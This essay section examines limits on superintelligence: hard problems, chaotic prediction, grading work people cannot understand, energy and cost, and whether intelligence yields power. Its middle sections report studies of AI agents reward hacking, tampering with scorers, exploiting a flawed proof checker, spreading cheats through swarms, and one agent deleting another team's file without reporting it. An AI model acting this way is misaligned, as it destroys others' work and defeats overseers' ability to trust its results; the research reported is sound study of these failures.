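
### Hard problems and good approximations

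A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Many theorists assumed that the worst cases of such problems take exponential time (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted this assumption. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that Claude found the core of the algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. The algorithm runs in $2^{o(n)}$ time, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$.

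The discovery has no direct practical use so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions. No computer could store an input that large.

Ordinary programs already solve many 3-SAT problems with a million variables, such as those used to check chip designs. Real problems usually have structure that lets a program rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. The theory describes the worst cases, so it's a poor guide to what a system can do with the problems people care about.

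A system can also settle for a good answer instead of the best one. A chess game with about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 turns can be played in more than $10^{120}$ ways. No machine will ever examine them all, but chess programs beat every human after examining a tiny fraction. Finding the shortest delivery route through thousands of towns can be extremely hard, but software can usually find one quickly that is only a few percent longer.

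Approximation fails when an almost correct answer is worthless. A 128-bit encryption key with one wrong bit doesn't decrypt anything, so an attacker has to find a weakness in the encryption method or steal the key. A superintelligence might be very good at finding such weaknesses, but it couldn't try every key.

Physics also sets limits, though most are far beyond current hardware. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second on 700 watts uses enough energy per operation to erase 240 million bits at that minimum, far more bits than one operation needs to erase. Logic also rules out some programs, such as one that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, and it makes AIXI impossible to run. But Genewein and colleagues concede that we can't tell from such limits whether a superintelligence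 could cure ageing or simulate a whole brain.

### Prediction in chaotic systems

Better measurements improve weather forecasts about as slowly as faster computers improve exhaustive search. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error of size $e$ doubles every $d$ days and a forecast is useless once the error reaches $E$, the forecast lasts

$$T=d\,\log_2\frac{E}{e}$$

days. Measuring ten times as accurately adds $3.3d$ days, however good the measurements already were. If errors double every day and a half, that is five days. Extending the forecast by another five days takes another tenfold improvement.

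The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow much faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in measurement would then extend forecasts by less than the one before, and detailed forecasts would fail after roughly two weeks however accurate the instruments were.

The difficulty of long-range prediction severely limits some uses of intelligence but hardly affects others. A superintelligence couldn't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next year, but anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January. An agent can also correct its course instead of predicting far ahead, as a cyclist stays upright by reacting to each wobble.

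Where the available evidence leaves real uncertainty, a superintelligence may have little advantage over a good human forecaster. If everything knowable before an election gives the favourite a 70% chance, even a perfect forecaster who picks the favourite will be wrong in 30% of such elections.

### Judging work that people don't understand

Every design also needs a signal that distinguishes better results from worse ones. AIXI uses a reward, and AlphaEvolve uses a scoring function. Even the Scientist AI needs observations that show whether its predictions were accurate.

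People can provide the signal for a lot of work they couldn't do themselves. For example, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that mathematicians had verified the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture by the next morning. But people can't reliably grade work whose reasoning they don't follow and whose results they can't easily test. The website that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper labels human understanding of it as "some parts". Lean can check the rest, but no comparable tool can check a plan to reform a health service.

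A flawed signal becomes more of a problem as the work gets better. Suppose a company scores 1,000 training methods and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the method's true quality plus an error. If both follow a bell curve, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real averages

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

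If quality and error vary equally, half of the advantage is real. Once the company has found most of the big improvements, the remaining methods might differ in quality by only a tenth as much as the errors do. Then only 1% of the advantage is real, and the company is mostly selecting for luck or for methods that exploit the scoring. Ding and Wang similarly argue that an imperfect checker limits how far self-improvement can go.

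### How often agents cheat

Agents also game their signals directly, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent might tamper with the program that scores it, or reach the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion.

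OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Google's rates were 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such large differences suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But even at 0.8%, about four agents in a swarm of 500 would cheat if each had one task, and one cheating agent can be enough to spoil a shared result.

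These figures cover only cheating that the testers could recognize. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looks for cheating with an AI monitor that may miss some cases, so it treats its figures as lower bounds. On tasks that people don't understand, nobody knows how much cheating goes unnoticed.

Telling agents not to cheat helps but isn't enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. With no warning, they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest warning reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although warnings made four models cheat more.

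### Cheating in groups

The experiment with the faulty proof checker shows how quickly a trick can spread among agents. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind had 100 agents play mathematicians in a simulated research community and try to prove 71 conjectures in Lean. The agents had a shared library, private messages and a public message board. According to tbreak, once one agent had found the flaw in the checker, false solutions to all the remaining problems appeared within 27 minutes.

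The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that about a quarter of the agents audited the false proofs, boycotted the task or filed complaints, which nobody was reading. skybrian's *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* quotes the paper's statement that the cheating began when the agents reached harder, open conjectures. We would expect this if agents look for shortcuts when honest work stops producing results, and a superintelligence would have to work on hard, open problems like these. But this was a single run with one kind of model, so the percentages may not apply to other swarms.

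*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides stronger evidence from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Among agents that saw a cheat, 94% cheated if it had been accepted, and 34% still cheated if an AI reviewer had rejected it.

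The habit also carried over to new problems. When the record of teammates' work was empty, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of agents that had not.

This is awkward for swarms, because sharing work is one of their main advantages. A swarm could hide rejected work from its members, but the members would also lose the record of honest failures, unless the grader could distinguish those from cheating.

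### Automated grading and open-ended goals

One remedy is to have AI do the grading, since it can check every step of an argument without getting tired. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an AI checker rejected all 10 invalid proofs in a test and accepted 8 of 11 valid ones. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A checker that wrongly accepted a quarter of invalid proofs would still have a 6% chance of rejecting all 10.

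The judge also needs to make different mistakes from the agent it judges. *QED* (2026) found that when the same model wrote and checked proofs, even in separate sessions, it often missed subtle flaws in its own work. More judges can cause other problems. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system that accepted a proof only if all its judges agreed, and counted a technical failure as a rejection. With five judges that each had a technical failure 5% of the time, such a system would reject 23% of correct proofs because of those failures alone. The system also kept critiques in its memory, so mistaken ones could mislead later attempts.

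Grading is harder still when quality is partly a matter of taste. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) notes that AI judges of scientific papers often give inconsistent scores when the model or the instructions change. It proposes rewarding what can be checked objectively, including whether a reviewer's claims have a factual basis. This makes the reward more reliable, but a factually correct review can still miss what matters about a paper.

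Another remedy is to replace the single score with an open-ended goal, such as exploring a subject and reporting anything interesting. An agent then has no fixed target to exploit, and it can pursue useful results that nobody thought to ask for. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined two such projects and found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their initial, impressive-sounding claims in favour of negative results. Some collaborators complained that settling on a negative result too early was also a kind of reward hacking.

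Two projects are far too few to show that open-ended goals prevent cheating. Open-ended goals make the signal harder to exploit but don't remove the need for one, because a person or an AI still has to judge what is interesting. An agent can learn to produce whatever an AI judge rates highly, and human judges are limited by what they understand.

The most promising solution is probably to test consequences when they appear soon enough, since people can measure how long a battery lasts without understanding its chemistry.

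### Energy, chips and money

The designs also compete for the same physical resources. Genewein and colleagues' estimate of tenfold yearly growth in computing power includes a 2.5-fold yearly increase in spending, which can't last. At that rate, an industry that spent $500 billion in one year would spend about $120 trillion six years later, roughly the yearly output of the world economy.

Even if spending stopped growing, better hardware and software would cut the cost of a given task about fourfold a year. A thousandfold gain would then take five years instead of three. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has recently fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. A shortage of money would slow progress but not stop it, unless research on chips and algorithms also slowed, and some of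 that research depends on the same spending.

Energy is more of a local problem than a global one for now. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, so a hundred of them would use about 3% of the world's electricity. But power stations, grid connections and chip factories take years to build, and better software can't shorten that time much.

Some major results need surprisingly little computing power. Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm took 14 million tokens to produce, while OpenAI's agents wrote about 9,000 times as many when working on Navier–Stokes. This comparison leaves out the computing power used to train the models, and the 3-SAT figure may not include failed attempts. Still, resource limits are likely to restrict how many problems a superintelligence could work on at once more than which problems it could solve.

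### Intelligence and power

Solving a problem is also different from being able to act on the solution. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring it. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge, tools and institutions.

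On this view, an AI's power depends on what people let it use, such as money, machines and access to other computers. An AI that designed a perfect vaccine would still need a factory to make it, a regulator to approve it and people willing to take it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to hand over control slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also think some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance, and predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

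The comparison with early humans can also support the opposite conclusion. People accumulated knowledge and tools because they were intelligent enough to develop them and pass them on, which other animals could do only in very limited ways. An AI could learn from what people have written and use existing software tools, so it wouldn't have to start from nothing.

An AI might not have to take power from anyone, because people have a reason to hand it over. As Gwern argues, organizations that let AI act will tend to outcompete those that don't. A modest advantage can also grow. An investor who earns 20% a year multiplies their money 38-fold in twenty years, compared with about fourfold at 7%. If an AI invested better than people do, it could make a great deal of money this way, though rivals would copy its methods and its large trades would move prices against it.

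Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence needs some means of affecting the world, but they may underestimate how quickly competition will lead people to supply those means. Their argument is mainly about how quickly a superintelligence would change the world. A system that had no money and was confined to one building could still meet Genewein and colleagues' definition if it outperformed the experts at intellectual work.
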